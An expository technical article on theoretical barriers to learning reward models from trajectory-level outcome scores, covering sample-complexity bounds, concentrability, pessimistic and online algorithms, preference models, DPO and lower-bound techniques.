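# Computational and statistical barriers in learning reward models from trajectory data

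## Rewards on trajectories and three costs of learning from them

A reward model is a function, fitted to data, that predicts how good a sequence of decisions is. It is used in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to increase a numerical score called the reward. In a game the rules supply the reward, but no rule does so for an essay or a piece of advice, so developers of language models fit a reward model to human judgements and train the language model to increase the predicted reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that developers have to learn the reward model first. The judgements are often scores or comparisons of whole answers, because scoring every step takes much more human work. A learner using such scores can run short of data, chances to ask for more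 feedback, or computing time, and theorists have proved separate bounds for each.

### States, actions and trajectories

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the learner is in some state and takes an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on that state and action. A policy assigns a probability to each action in every state. The horizon $H$ is the number of steps, and $k$ is the number of actions available at each step. A trajectory is one complete run, $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_H, a_H)$, where $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and action at step $h$. The value of a policy is the average total reward of the trajectories it produces, and the learner's goal is to find a policy whose value is close to the best possible.

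A language model fits this scheme naturally, as *From r to Q* (2024) and later *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) set out. The model is the policy, and it writes a response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt and all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. A trajectory is a prompt with its full response. The transitions are deterministic and known, since each action adds a token to the end of the prefix. But the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the response. After $h$ tokens there are $k^h$ possible prefixes for each prompt, and different prefixes never lead to the same later state. Theorists mostly fix the response length at $H$ for convenience, but in practice it varies and can be long. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, allowed responses of up to 65,536 tokens in the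 later part of the training run that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes.

### Outcome rewards, process rewards and reward models

An outcome reward is one score for a whole trajectory, given at its end. For mathematics and programming, it is often a yes or no. DeepSeek's training program compared final answers to mathematics problems with the known solutions and ran code against test cases. It also rewarded correct formatting. In decision-process terms, the reward is zero for every token except the last, which receives the entire score.

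A process reward scores each step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the trade-off between outcome and process rewards. Outcome rewards are easy to collect wherever an automatic checker exists, but they do not show which step caused a failure. Process rewards give denser feedback but are harder to collect and, when badly specified, easier for the model to exploit.

Theorists do not all mean the same thing by an outcome score, and the difference affects how much a single label can reveal. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, take it to be a sum,

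$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h),$$

where every step has a reward of its own but the data show only the total. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, assume instead that each prompt has exactly one correct response. Their outcome reward is 1 if the whole response matches it and 0 otherwise, and their process reward is 1 for a prefix that is correct so far. A yes-or-no score of this kind can still be written as a sum, with zeros everywhere except at the last step. Even so, a label of "17 steps out of 20" carries more than a label of "wrong". Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study sums as well as other ways of combining step rewards, among them a product that equals 1 only if every step succeeds.

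Reward models come in the same two types. An outcome reward model predicts the score of a trajectory, and a process reward model predicts the score of a step. As Jia and colleagues point out, the type of model need not match the type of label used to train it. A developer who has only totals can still look for a step-level function whose predictions add up to those totals. Comparisons can also serve as labels. In the common Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers trajectory $\tau$ to trajectory $\tau'$ is $\sigma(R(\tau) - R(\tau'))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

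### Three costs

In the offline setting, the learner receives $n$ labelled trajectories that an earlier policy produced, and cannot choose which ones. For example, DeepSeek fitted a safety reward model to 106,000 prompts with model-written responses, each labelled safe or unsafe, and a helpfulness reward model to 66,000 pairs of responses. The cost here is $n$, but how much the learner can learn from $n$ trajectories depends heavily on the earlier policy. If that policy never produced a good answer, the data contain no label for one.

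A learner may also be able to make reward queries, each of which requests the reward of a trajectory, or part of one, that the learner chooses. The number of these queries is $q$. The learner can base each query on the rewards it has already received, which is impossible with a fixed dataset. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) treats the offline setting as the special case in which the learner draws every response from its starting model, regardless of the rewards received so far. When queries return only outcome scores, being able to choose them does not always make up for the lack of per-step rewards. For example, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies a problem that is easy with a reward at each step but hard with one reward at the end.

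Real training runs make many reward queries. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 scored responses in each, or about 5.3 million queries. A smaller run in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), which taught a model to write programs in the language Dafny, made an estimated 199,662 calls to Dafny's proof checker. Whether this many queries is a burden depends on where the rewards come from. Checking a number against an answer key takes almost no time or money, while a human label or a long formal proof check can be slow and expensive. For this reason, Foster and colleagues consider feedback often scarcer than computation.

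The remaining cost is computation, which is measured most directly by running time. Lower bounds on running time are very hard to prove, so theorists often give the learner an oracle, a black box that answers one kind of question, and count the questions instead. Foster and colleagues use an oracle that draws a response from the language model. Each draw takes some time, so a learner that needs $10^{12}$ draws is slow even if the rest of its computation is fast. They count draws separately from reward queries, and the two counts can differ because a learner can draw many responses and ask for the reward of only a few.

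### One test for two kinds of barrier

In this literature, a barrier is a lower bound, meaning a proof, or at least strong evidence, that no learner can succeed with less than a certain amount of a resource. How that amount grows with $H$ matters most. Polynomial growth, such as $H^2$ or $H^4$, is often manageable, but exponential growth, such as $2^H$, soon becomes unmanageable.

A barrier is computational if unlimited computation would remove it. In that case, the data determine a good answer, but working it out takes too long. Otherwise the barrier is statistical, and the learner needs information that the data don't contain. The classification depends on what the learner is given, because revealing a hidden fact can change the barrier in the same task from one kind to the other.

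Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, illustrates the distinction with a problem about networks. Each pair among a million points is linked with probability one half. Then a group of points is chosen at random and every pair within it is linked, which makes the group a clique. If the group has fewer than about 40 members, the barrier is statistical, and no procedure can reliably detect the group because cliques of that size occur by chance anyway. An exhaustive search over small sets of points can find a larger group, but it is hopelessly slow, and every known fast algorithm needs a group with on the order of 1,000 members, the square root of a million. Statisticians can prove that detection is impossible below the first threshold, but Wein stresses that there is no proof that fast detection is impossible between the two. The evidence for hardness there comes from showing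 that broad families of algorithms fail.

The same division appears in text generation. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) construct two tasks in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*. In each, an algorithm must produce a string of $H$ zeros and ones that satisfies a given condition and that a given generator, which samples one digit at a time, can produce.

In one of these tasks, a string meets the condition if it has an even number of ones. The generator picks the first $H-1$ digits by fair coin flips, then sets the last digit to make the number of ones odd, except after one secret sequence of $H-1$ digits, when it makes the number even. Only one string therefore meets the condition, and the only way to find it is to try the secret sequence. This takes on the order of $2^{H-1}$ calls to the generator, regardless of computing power.

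In the other task, nothing is hidden from the learner. The generator can produce every string, and a string meets the condition if the known weights of the positions that hold a one add up to a known total. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every case quickly unless P = NP. A learner with unlimited computation could solve it by checking all $2^H$ strings, without new data.

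### A hidden string of twenty digits

A small example shows how much the costs can differ. One string of $H = 20$ decimal digits ($k = 10$) is correct, and the learner starts with no information about which one. A checker outside the learner's control replies to each query with 1 or 0.

Suppose the checker scores only full strings. There are $10^{20}$ candidates, and each failed query rules out one of them. A search that never repeats itself takes about $5 \times 10^{19}$ queries on average, or close to 1,600 years at a billion queries a second. With as many queries as DeepSeek made for R1-Zero, the chance of hitting the string would be about one in 19 trillion. The learner can't speed up the search by choosing a clever order, since a 0 for one string gives no information about which of the others is right. By the test above, the barrier is statistical as long as the learner can only query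 the checker, because the replies are then its only source of information about the string.

If the checker instead scores prefixes, replying 1 when the digits so far are correct, the learner can try the ten possible first digits until one earns a 1, keep it, and move on to the second place. Finding all 20 digits this way takes at most 200 queries, and about 110 on average. In general, the worst case falls from $k^H$ to $kH$. The string holds about 66 bits of information. A query about the next digit yields nearly half a bit on average, while the first query about a full string yields less than $10^{-18}$ bits.

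The learner needs only 200 queries partly because the scores are finer and partly because it can build each query on the last success. Suppose the data were instead a million random strings collected in advance, with every prefix scored. About one string in ten would have the first digit right, one in a hundred the first two, and one in a million the first six, so the learner would find roughly six digits and then run out of useful data.

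Something similar happened in the Tenex operating system, as Lampson (1983) describes in *Hints for Computer System Design*. Tenex compared a password guess with the correct password one character at a time, and waited three seconds after a wrong guess to slow attackers down. An attacker could place a guess in memory so that its first character was the last one on a page and the next page did not exist. Tenex reported a bad password if that character was wrong, but if it was right, Tenex tried to read the second character and reported the missing page instead. This accidentally made Tenex a prefix checker, so with 128 possible characters, an attacker could find a password of length $H$ in about $64H$ tries on average, compared with $128^H/2$ for blind guessing.

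Botta and colleagues give the corresponding count for language generation, where $kH$ calls are enough with a perfect prefix checker. They add that a trained checker is not perfect and is probably less accurate on prefixes unlike those it was trained on.

The example is also harsher than ordinary training in one respect, because a language model rarely starts from blind guessing. Training begins from a base model that has already learned from a large body of text. If the base model gave each correct digit a probability of 0.9, it would write the whole string correctly 12% of the time, or about once in eight samples. At 0.5 per digit, it would succeed about once in a million samples. When R1-Zero began training, 15.6% of its single attempts at problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, were correct, so there were plenty of successes to reward on those problems.

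Jia and colleagues proved that a learner can fit an accurate reward model using a number of labelled trajectories polynomial in $H$. But Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu proved that training on outcome rewards can require a number of reward queries exponential in $H$.

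## Learning a reward model from labelled trajectories

Jia and colleagues work in the offline setting, with $n$ scored trajectories from an earlier policy $\mu$, the data policy. The learner wants a reward for every single step, and the method is ordinary least squares. The learner starts from a class $\mathcal R$ of candidate reward functions, adds up each candidate's step rewards along every trajectory, and keeps the candidate whose totals come closest to the recorded scores $R_i$:

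$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal R} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h^i, a_h^i) - R_i \Big)^2 .$$

The learner wants to use this reward model to find a better policy than $\mu$, so the model has to predict the value of policies that did not produce the data. Write $J(\pi)$ for the true value of a policy $\pi$ and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ for its value under the fitted rewards. Theorem 1 of Jia and colleagues bounds the difference. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

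$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi)\, L}{n}}, \qquad L = \log(|\mathcal R|/\delta),$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant. $C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi)$ is the state-action concentrability, the largest ratio, over steps, between how often $\pi$ and $\mu$ visit the same state and action. The term $L$ grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. To bring the error down to $\varepsilon$, the learner needs on the order of $H^3 C_{\mathrm{sa}} L / \varepsilon^2$ trajectories, which is polynomial in $H$.

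### What the theorem assumes

The proof uses all of the following conditions.

- **Markov structure.** The task is a Markov decision process, and $\mu$ chooses each action from the current state alone. The $n$ trajectories are independent.
- **Additive rewards.** Each score is exactly the sum of the true step rewards $r^\star(s_h, a_h)$, without noise.
- **Realizability.** The class $\mathcal R$ is finite and contains $r^\star$.
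- **Scale.** The total reward of every trajectory lies between 0 and 1, under $r^\star$ and under every candidate.
- **Coverage.** $C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi)$ is finite, so $\mu$ sometimes visits every state and action that $\pi$ visits. The bound is useful only if the ratio is also small.

Even under these conditions, the learner may not recover the true step rewards. A candidate that adds 0.01 to every true reward at step 3 and subtracts 0.01 from every true reward at step 4 gives each trajectory the same total, so no amount of outcome data can rule it out. The learner can still compare policies, because their values do not change either. But the theorem does not guarantee that $\hat r$ can identify the step at which a solution went wrong.

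### From a good fit to a good prediction

The proof first shows that $\hat r$ is accurate on trajectories from $\mu$, then extends this result to other policies. Let $f = \hat r - r^\star$ be the model's error at a step, and let $F(\tau) = \sum_h f(s_h, a_h)$ be its error on a whole trajectory.

Accuracy under $\mu$ has a short proof. The scores contain no noise, so $r^\star$ fits them exactly, and the least-squares solution must too. If a candidate's mean squared error under $\mu$ is $v$, it must be wrong on at least a fraction $v$ of trajectories, because its error on any trajectory lies between $-1$ and $1$. The probability that it is correct on all $n$ independent trajectories is therefore at most $(1-v)^n \le e^{-nv}$. By a union bound over all candidates, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no candidate with $v > L/n$ fits all $n$ scores exactly. Hence $\mathbb E_\mu[F^2] \le L/n$.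 Jia and colleagues use a more general inequality that gives the same rate with a larger constant.

The obvious way to transfer this to $\pi$ is to reweight whole trajectories. If $\pi$ produces no trajectory more than $C_{\mathrm{traj}}$ times as often as $\mu$ does, then

$$\mathbb E_\pi[F^2] \le C_{\mathrm{traj}} \, \mathbb E_\mu[F^2],$$

and the learner needs about $C_{\mathrm{traj}} L/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. The trouble is that the trajectory concentrability $C_{\mathrm{traj}}$ multiplies the ratios of all $H$ steps.

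Suppose $H = 20$, with one state per step and ten actions per state. This resembles the hidden string of twenty digits, except that the score is now the sum of a reward for each digit. The data policy $\mu$ picks actions uniformly at random, while $\pi$ always takes one particular action. At each step $\pi$ takes that action ten times as often as $\mu$ does, so $C_{\mathrm{sa}} = 10$. But $\mu$ produces $\pi$'s whole trajectory with probability $10^{-20}$, so $C_{\mathrm{traj}} = 10^{20}$. With $L = 20$ (roughly 485 million candidates) and a target error of 0.1, the naive bound requires $2 \times 10^{23}$ trajectories and Theorem 1 requires $1.6 \times 10^8$, ignoring constants.

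### The Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma

Theorem 1 avoids the trajectory ratio through what Jia and colleagues call the Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma:

$$\mathbb E_\pi[F^2] \;\lesssim\; H^3\, C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi)\; \mathbb E_\mu[F^2].$$

This is surprising because errors at different steps can cancel. Suppose a two-step problem begins with action $x$ or $y$, both of which lead to the same state $m$, where the choice is between $u$ and $v$. A model overestimates the rewards of $x$ and $u$ by 0.5 each and underestimates those of $y$ and $v$ by 0.5 each. Its totals are right for $x$ followed by $v$ and for $y$ followed by $u$, but it overestimates the total for $x$ followed by $u$ by 1. If the data contained only the first two combinations, this error would not show up.

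A data policy that meets the assumptions can't produce such data. Its choice at $m$ can't depend on whether $x$ or $y$ came before, so if it uses all four actions, it also produces $x$ followed by $u$. With fair coin flips, the model is off by one point on half of the trajectories, and least squares rejects it.

The original proof generalises this observation. Given the state at step $h$, the parts of the trajectory before and after it are independent. If the total error is nearly always smaller than some $\eta$, the error accumulated before a typical state must be close to a fixed number, and the error after it close to minus that number. Otherwise, the independent variation in the two parts would show up in the total. States where this fails are rare under $\mu$, and $\pi$ reaches them at most $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ times as often. Summing the probability of reaching such a state over all steps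 contributes one factor of $H$. On a trajectory that avoids these states, each step adds at most $5\eta$ to the error, so the total is at most $5H\eta$. Squaring this total contributes the other two factors of $H$.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, found a much simpler proof, which also lowers the factor from $H^3$ to $H$. Their version bounds the square of the average error, and Theorem 1 needs nothing more:

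$$\big(\mathbb E_\pi[F]\big)^2 \;\le\; H\, C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi)\; \mathbb E_\mu[F^2].$$

The argument fits in a few lines. For simplicity, let every trajectory start in the same state $s_1$. Let $V(s)$ be the average error still to come after reaching state $s$ if $\mu$ chooses the remaining actions, and define

$$D_h = f(s_h, a_h) + V(s_{h+1}) - V(s_h),$$

with $V = 0$ after the last step. $D_h$ measures how far step $h$ changes the expected total. When the $D_h$ are added up, the intermediate $V$ terms cancel, which leaves $F = V(s_1) + \sum_h D_h$.

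Under $\mu$, each $D_h$ averages zero whatever happened earlier. The $D_h$ are therefore uncorrelated, and

$$\mathbb E_\mu[F^2] = V(s_1)^2 + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb E_\mu[D_h^2].$$

Under $\pi$, they need not average zero. Let $w_h$ be the ratio between how often $\pi$ and $\mu$ visit the pair $(s_h, a_h)$. The environment chooses the next state in the same way under both policies, so

$$\mathbb E_\pi[D_h] = \mathbb E_\mu[w_h D_h] = \mathbb E_\mu[(w_h - 1) D_h].$$

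The average of $(w_h-1)^2$ under $\mu$ equals the average of $w_h$ under $\pi$ minus one, which is at most $C_{\mathrm{sa}} - 1$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives $(\mathbb E_\pi[D_h])^2 \le (C_{\mathrm{sa}}-1)\,\mathbb E_\mu[D_h^2]$. Applying the same inequality to the sum over steps gives

$$\big(\mathbb E_\pi[F]\big)^2 \le \big(1 + H(C_{\mathrm{sa}}-1)\big)\Big(V(s_1)^2 + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb E_\mu[D_h^2]\Big) \le H\,C_{\mathrm{sa}}\,\mathbb E_\mu[F^2].$$

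The Markov property matters only for the claim that $D_h$ has mean zero conditional on any past. This claim would fail if $\mu$ could depend on anything before the current state.

The table shows what each bound requires in the ten-action example for $L = 20$ and an error of 0.1, and how that requirement changes when the horizon doubles.

| Bound | Trajectories | $H = 20$ | $H = 40$ |
|---|---|---|---|
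| Reweighting whole trajectories | $C_{\mathrm{traj}} L/\varepsilon^2$ | $2 \times 10^{23}$ | $2 \times 10^{43}$ |
| Theorem 1 with the original lemma | $H^3 C_{\mathrm{sa}} L/\varepsilon^2$ | $1.6 \times 10^8$ | $1.3 \times 10^9$ |
| Theorem 1 with the sharper lemma | $H C_{\mathrm{sa}} L/\varepsilon^2$ | $4 \times 10^5$ | $8 \times 10^5$ |

These numbers show how the bounds grow, but they can't be used to decide how much data to collect. The constants in the original proof would multiply the middle row by more than 100,000. But the bounds hold for any class of reward functions, and a particular problem can be far easier. In the ten-action example with $H = 20$, the total is a linear function of 200 unknown step rewards, so 181 noise-free scores from suitably varied trajectories determine the total of every other trajectory.

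### From a reward model to a policy

Jia and colleagues use the reward model to learn a good policy by converting the data. The learner splits the trajectories into two halves and fits $\hat r$ to one of them. In the other half, it replaces the scores with the fitted reward $\hat r(s_h, a_h)$ at each step. Any offline algorithm that uses step rewards can then run on the converted half. If that algorithm's policy comes within $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{alg}}$ of the best value under the fitted rewards, its true value falls short of the best by at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{alg}}$ plus a term like the one in Theorem 1.

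That extra term depends on the largest $C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi)$ over all policies the algorithm might return. The algorithm searches for a policy with high predicted reward, so it tends to favour policies whose reward $\hat r$ overestimates, and these can't be identified in advance. The data must therefore cover every policy in the class, including bad ones.

A more cautious method, called pessimism, removes this requirement. The learner keeps every model of the rewards and transitions that fits the data almost as well as the best one. It judges each policy by its lowest value among these models and chooses the policy whose lowest value is highest. A policy that looks good only because the data contain little information about it will usually do badly in one of these models. For this method, Jia and colleagues prove a bound of the same order that depends only on how well the data cover the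 best policy.

Even with a reward at every step, some problems require at least $C_{\mathrm{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, so step labels would not remove the dependence on coverage. Replacing step labels with totals therefore increases the number of trajectories needed by at most a factor polynomial in $H$. Jia and colleagues suggest that any larger gap seen in practice comes from the algorithms rather than from missing information. This inference depends on $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ being small, but in text, where every prefix is a separate state, $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ can be as large as the trajectory ratio.

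### Matching bounds for noisy scores

In June 2026, Ren and Xie worked out more precisely how much harder learning is without step labels. They let each step reward range from 0 to 1, so totals range from 0 to $H$, and allowed noisy scores that are correct on average.

The algorithm OPAC (Outcome-based Pessimistic Actor-Critic) fits the reward function together with a value function, which estimates the total reward still to come. For its current policy, the learner searches for a pair of functions that minimises a weighted sum of three terms. The first is the policy's estimated gain over the data policy, and minimising it makes the estimate pessimistic. The second measures how far the value function is inconsistent with the reward function from one step to the next, and the third is the squared error in fitting the scores. The learner then raises the probability of actions with a high estimated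 value and repeats the search. After the last round, it picks one of the policies it has produced at random and follows it for the whole trajectory.

OPAC comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy with about $H^4 C_{\mathrm{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, where $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ refers only to the best policy. The theorem requires a realizable reward class and a value class that contains good approximations to the values of all policies. The value class must also contain good approximations to the result of updating any of its members by one step under any candidate reward, a condition called Bellman completeness.

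Ren and Xie also prove that some problems require on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, whatever the algorithm. Their hard problem is a chain with one state per step and two actions. A hidden string of $H$ bits marks the better action at each step. The better action earns $(1+\Delta)/2$ and the other earns $(1-\Delta)/2$. The data policy flips a fair coin at every step, so $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is only 2. The score is $H$ with probability equal to the true total reward divided by $H$, and 0 otherwise.

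The bound holds because each such score carries little information. A random trajectory contains the better action about $H/2$ times, give or take $\sqrt H/2$. That variation moves the probability of a high score away from one half by only about $\Delta/(2\sqrt H)$. The information in a slightly biased coin flip grows with the square of the bias, so each score carries on the order of $\Delta^2/H$ bits. The learner must find $H$ bits, which takes on the order of $H^2/\Delta^2$ trajectories. If it gets a constant fraction of them wrong, it loses about $H\Delta$ in value. Setting this loss equal to $\varepsilon$ gives on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories.

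For comparison, Ren and Xie cite an earlier lower bound of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ for data with step labels. Outcome labels therefore require $H$ times as many trajectories, or give $\sqrt H$ times the error for the same amount of data. The gap is wider on the chain itself. If every step had its own noisy yes-or-no label, each trajectory would carry information of order $\Delta^2$ about every bit, and about $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories would be enough. Outcome labels on the chain require $H^2$ times as many trajectories, or give $H$ times the error for the same amount of data.

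The exponents in these results look inconsistent because the results use different scales. An error of $\varepsilon$ on totals up to $H$ is equivalent to an error of $\varepsilon/H$ on totals up to 1, so moving to the larger scale multiplies $n$ by $H^2$.

| Result | Totals in $[0,1]$ | Totals in $[0,H]$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward fit, original lemma | $H^3 C_{\mathrm{sa}} L/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^5 C_{\mathrm{sa}} L/\varepsilon^2$ |
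| Reward fit, sharper lemma | $H C_{\mathrm{sa}} L/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^3 C_{\mathrm{sa}} L/\varepsilon^2$ |
| OPAC, without class sizes | $H^2 C_{\mathrm{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^4 C_{\mathrm{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Lower bound on the chain | $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ |

On the chain, the sharper reward fit needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, which is consistent with the lower bound. Its bound shows only $H^3$ explicitly, but it also contains a factor of $L$. The chain has $2^H$ possible reward functions, so $L$ is at least $0.69H$, which supplies the remaining factor of $H$. Bounded noise changes only the constants in the fit, so it does not explain the difference between $H^3$ and $H^4$.

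OPAC's full bound contains the logarithms of its class sizes, which Ren and Xie's notation hides. By the same count, these logarithms are at least of order $H$ on the chain, so the full bound is at least of order $H^5/\varepsilon^2$. OPAC's bound and the lower bound agree in the sense that Ren and Xie state, but they differ by a factor of about $H$ on the chain, the problem used to prove the lower bound.

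The results above concern trajectory scores that are sums of step rewards. For a score that equals 1 only if every step succeeds, Ren and Xie prove an exponential lower bound, even with good coverage.

### Preferences between trajectories

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score either one. Jia and colleagues extend Theorem 1 to such comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. The data policy produces $n$ pairs of trajectories, and the learner chooses the reward function that makes the observed preferences most likely. Comparisons reveal only differences in total reward, but choosing between two policies depends only on such differences.

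To reuse the lemma, Jia and colleagues join the two trajectories of a pair into one trajectory of $2H$ steps and reverse the sign of the rewards in the second half. The total of the long trajectory is then the difference between the two original totals. Its state-action ratio is the larger of the two original ratios, so it does not multiply them. If totals lie between 0 and $V_{\max}$, the error in predicted differences is of order

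$$H^{3/2}\, V_{\max}\, e^{2V_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{sa}} L}{n}} .$$

The exponential factor arises because a lopsided comparison gives little information about the size of the reward difference. If the total rewards of two trajectories differ by 5, the better one wins 99.3% of the time, and if they differ by 6, it wins 99.8%, so telling these cases apart takes many comparisons. For a fixed error, the factors in $V_{\max}$ multiply $n$ by about 55 when $V_{\max} = 1$ and by about $10^{10}$ when $V_{\max} = 5$. Jia and colleagues regard this dependence as a property of the Bradley–Terry model, not a weakness of their proof.

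Ren and Xie obtain a preference version of OPAC by replacing the squared loss with a logistic loss. The leading term of the bound still has a factor of $H^2$, but the bound also contains a constant that grows exponentially in $\gamma H$, where $\gamma$ is the weight that the preference model gives to a difference in total reward. With $\gamma = 1$ and $H = 20$, this constant multiplies the required number of pairs by about $10^9$. These guarantees are therefore polynomial in $H$ only if $\gamma$ times the range of total rewards does not grow with $H$.

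The lemma also applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train language models on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO adjusts the policy directly and treats $\beta \log(\pi(\tau)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau))$ as the reward of a trajectory, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from it. When transitions are deterministic, this logarithm is a sum of one term per step, which is the form the lemma requires. Jia and colleagues prove a bound of the same order as the one for explicit reward models, with the size of the policy class in place of the size of the reward class.

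Earlier analyses of DPO mostly relied on the trajectory ratio, so the improvement can be exponential. But the improvement appears only where different histories lead to the same state, as in robotics. Jia and colleagues note that in the usual token-by-token setting for language models, the last state contains the whole trajectory, so the improvement disappears. Their theorem also assumes that every trajectory's implicit reward lies between $-V_{\max}$ and $V_{\max}$. This caps the trajectory ratio at $e^{V_{\max}/\beta}$, although the ratio does not appear in the bound.

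### Learners that collect their own trajectories

Research on trajectory-level feedback began with learners that gather data as they learn. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2021) and Chatterji, Pacchiano, Bartlett and Jordan (2021) studied learners that receive one piece of feedback per episode. This work relied on simple structure, mainly a small number of states or linear rewards.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* contains a result for general reward and value classes. Without a fixed dataset there is no data policy to compare with, so the theorem uses a property of the environment called coverability:

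$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \min_{\mu_1, \ldots, \mu_H} \; \max_{h,\, \pi,\, s,\, a} \; \frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)} .$$

Here $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and each $\mu_h$ can be any distribution over states and actions. Coverability is the smallest concentrability that an ideal dataset could achieve for all policies at once. In the ten-action example, coverability is 10 because no distribution covers ten actions better than the uniform one. The learner does not need to know the ideal distributions.

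In each round the learner chooses a value function and a reward function together. It looks for a pair that promises a high value from the starting state, fits the scores so far, and is consistent from step to step. It then runs $H$ new episodes. In the $h$-th of them it follows the policy that looks best under the new value function for $h$ steps, then switches to a fixed reference policy. With totals in $[0,1]$, a realizable reward class and a realizable and complete value class, the number of episodes needed is about

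$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\, d\, H^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $d$ measures the size of the classes, roughly as the number of parameters. Each episode uses one reward query.

The learner has to choose the two functions together, whereas in the offline setting it could fit the rewards first. Many reward functions may agree on the trajectories seen. If the learner commits to one that wrongly gives a low reward to an unexplored region, it may never go there and see the score that would correct the error. In the worst case, no number of episodes is enough. A joint search avoids this problem because the learner can pick the most favourable reward function that still fits the data, and then test it.

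### Data without a promise of speed

These theorems bound the number of trajectories or episodes, but they do not guarantee an algorithm that runs in a reasonable time. Jia and colleagues say their analysis concerns statistical complexity, not algorithmic details. Theorem 1 assumes that the learner has found the best-fitting candidate, and OPAC requires a joint search over all value and reward functions in every round. The online algorithm must solve a maximisation problem with a minimisation inside it, which *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* describes as computationally inefficient. Yuan and colleagues include a term in their guarantee for how far the optimiser falls short of the best fit, but they do not bound the time needed to make that term small.

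The size of the class can affect the computation needed far more than the data needed. If the candidates are the $10^{20}$ possible strings of twenty digits, the data bounds depend on their number only through its natural logarithm, which is about 46. A learner that had to try the candidates one at a time would have $10^{20}$ to try.

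## Outcome labels that are too uninformative for any learner

A learner cannot tell which of several reward functions is correct if they would all have produced the same data, even with unlimited computing time. The polynomial guarantees rule this case out by assuming that the data cover the relevant states and actions and that each score is a sum of step rewards. Without these assumptions, there are problems in which every learner needs exponentially many labelled trajectories. The proofs all compare problems with different best policies but nearly identical data.

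### How to prove that no learner can succeed

Take two problems, A and B, such that no policy is good in both. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the probability distributions of the whole dataset, labels included, in A and in B. The total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same event. Let $E$ be the event that the learner outputs a policy that is good in A. The learner fails in A with probability $1 - P(E)$, and it fails in B with probability at least $Q(E)$, because a policy that is good in A is bad in B. The two failure probabilities therefore add up to at least

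$$1 - P(E) + Q(E) \;\ge\; 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

In at least one of the problems, the learner fails with probability $(1-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q))/2$ or more. This argument is Le Cam's two-point method. It makes no assumption about how the learner turns data into a policy, so the bound holds however much computation the learner uses.

The method applies to the hidden string of twenty digits. Suppose the dataset contains $n$ random strings, each labeled 1 if it is the correct string and 0 otherwise. The correct string is $x$ in problem A and $y$ in problem B. If the same random strings come up in both problems, all the labels agree unless $x$ or $y$ is among them, which happens with probability at most $2n/10^{20}$. This also bounds the total variation distance. With a million strings the bound is $2 \times 10^{-14}$, so the learner fails in one of the two problems almost half the time. If all $10^{20}$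 strings are equally likely to be correct, the learner names the correct one with probability at most $(n+1)/10^{20}$.

Comparing two candidates is enough here because the data contain no clue until the correct string turns up. When every label contains a small clue, a proof usually needs many candidates. Ren and Xie use at least $e^{H/8}$ hidden strings to prove their $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ bound for noisy sums, and any two of the strings differ in at least $H/8$ places. They make the reward gap $\Delta$ between good and bad actions so small that $n$ trajectories provide at most $H/32$ nats of information for telling two strings apart (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Picking one string out of $e^{H/8}$ takes about $H/8$ nats. Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum probability of error when information is limited, then implies that every learner picks the wrong string at least half the time for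 some hidden string. The gap $\Delta = H/(16\sqrt n)$ is small enough for this argument, and the learner then loses at least $H^2/(1024\sqrt n)$ in value on average.

Such a bound applies only to learners that have no more information than the proof assumes. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) proves that the number of outcomes needed to detect a fault at one step can grow exponentially with the number of steps after it, but only for tests given the final labels without the trajectories.

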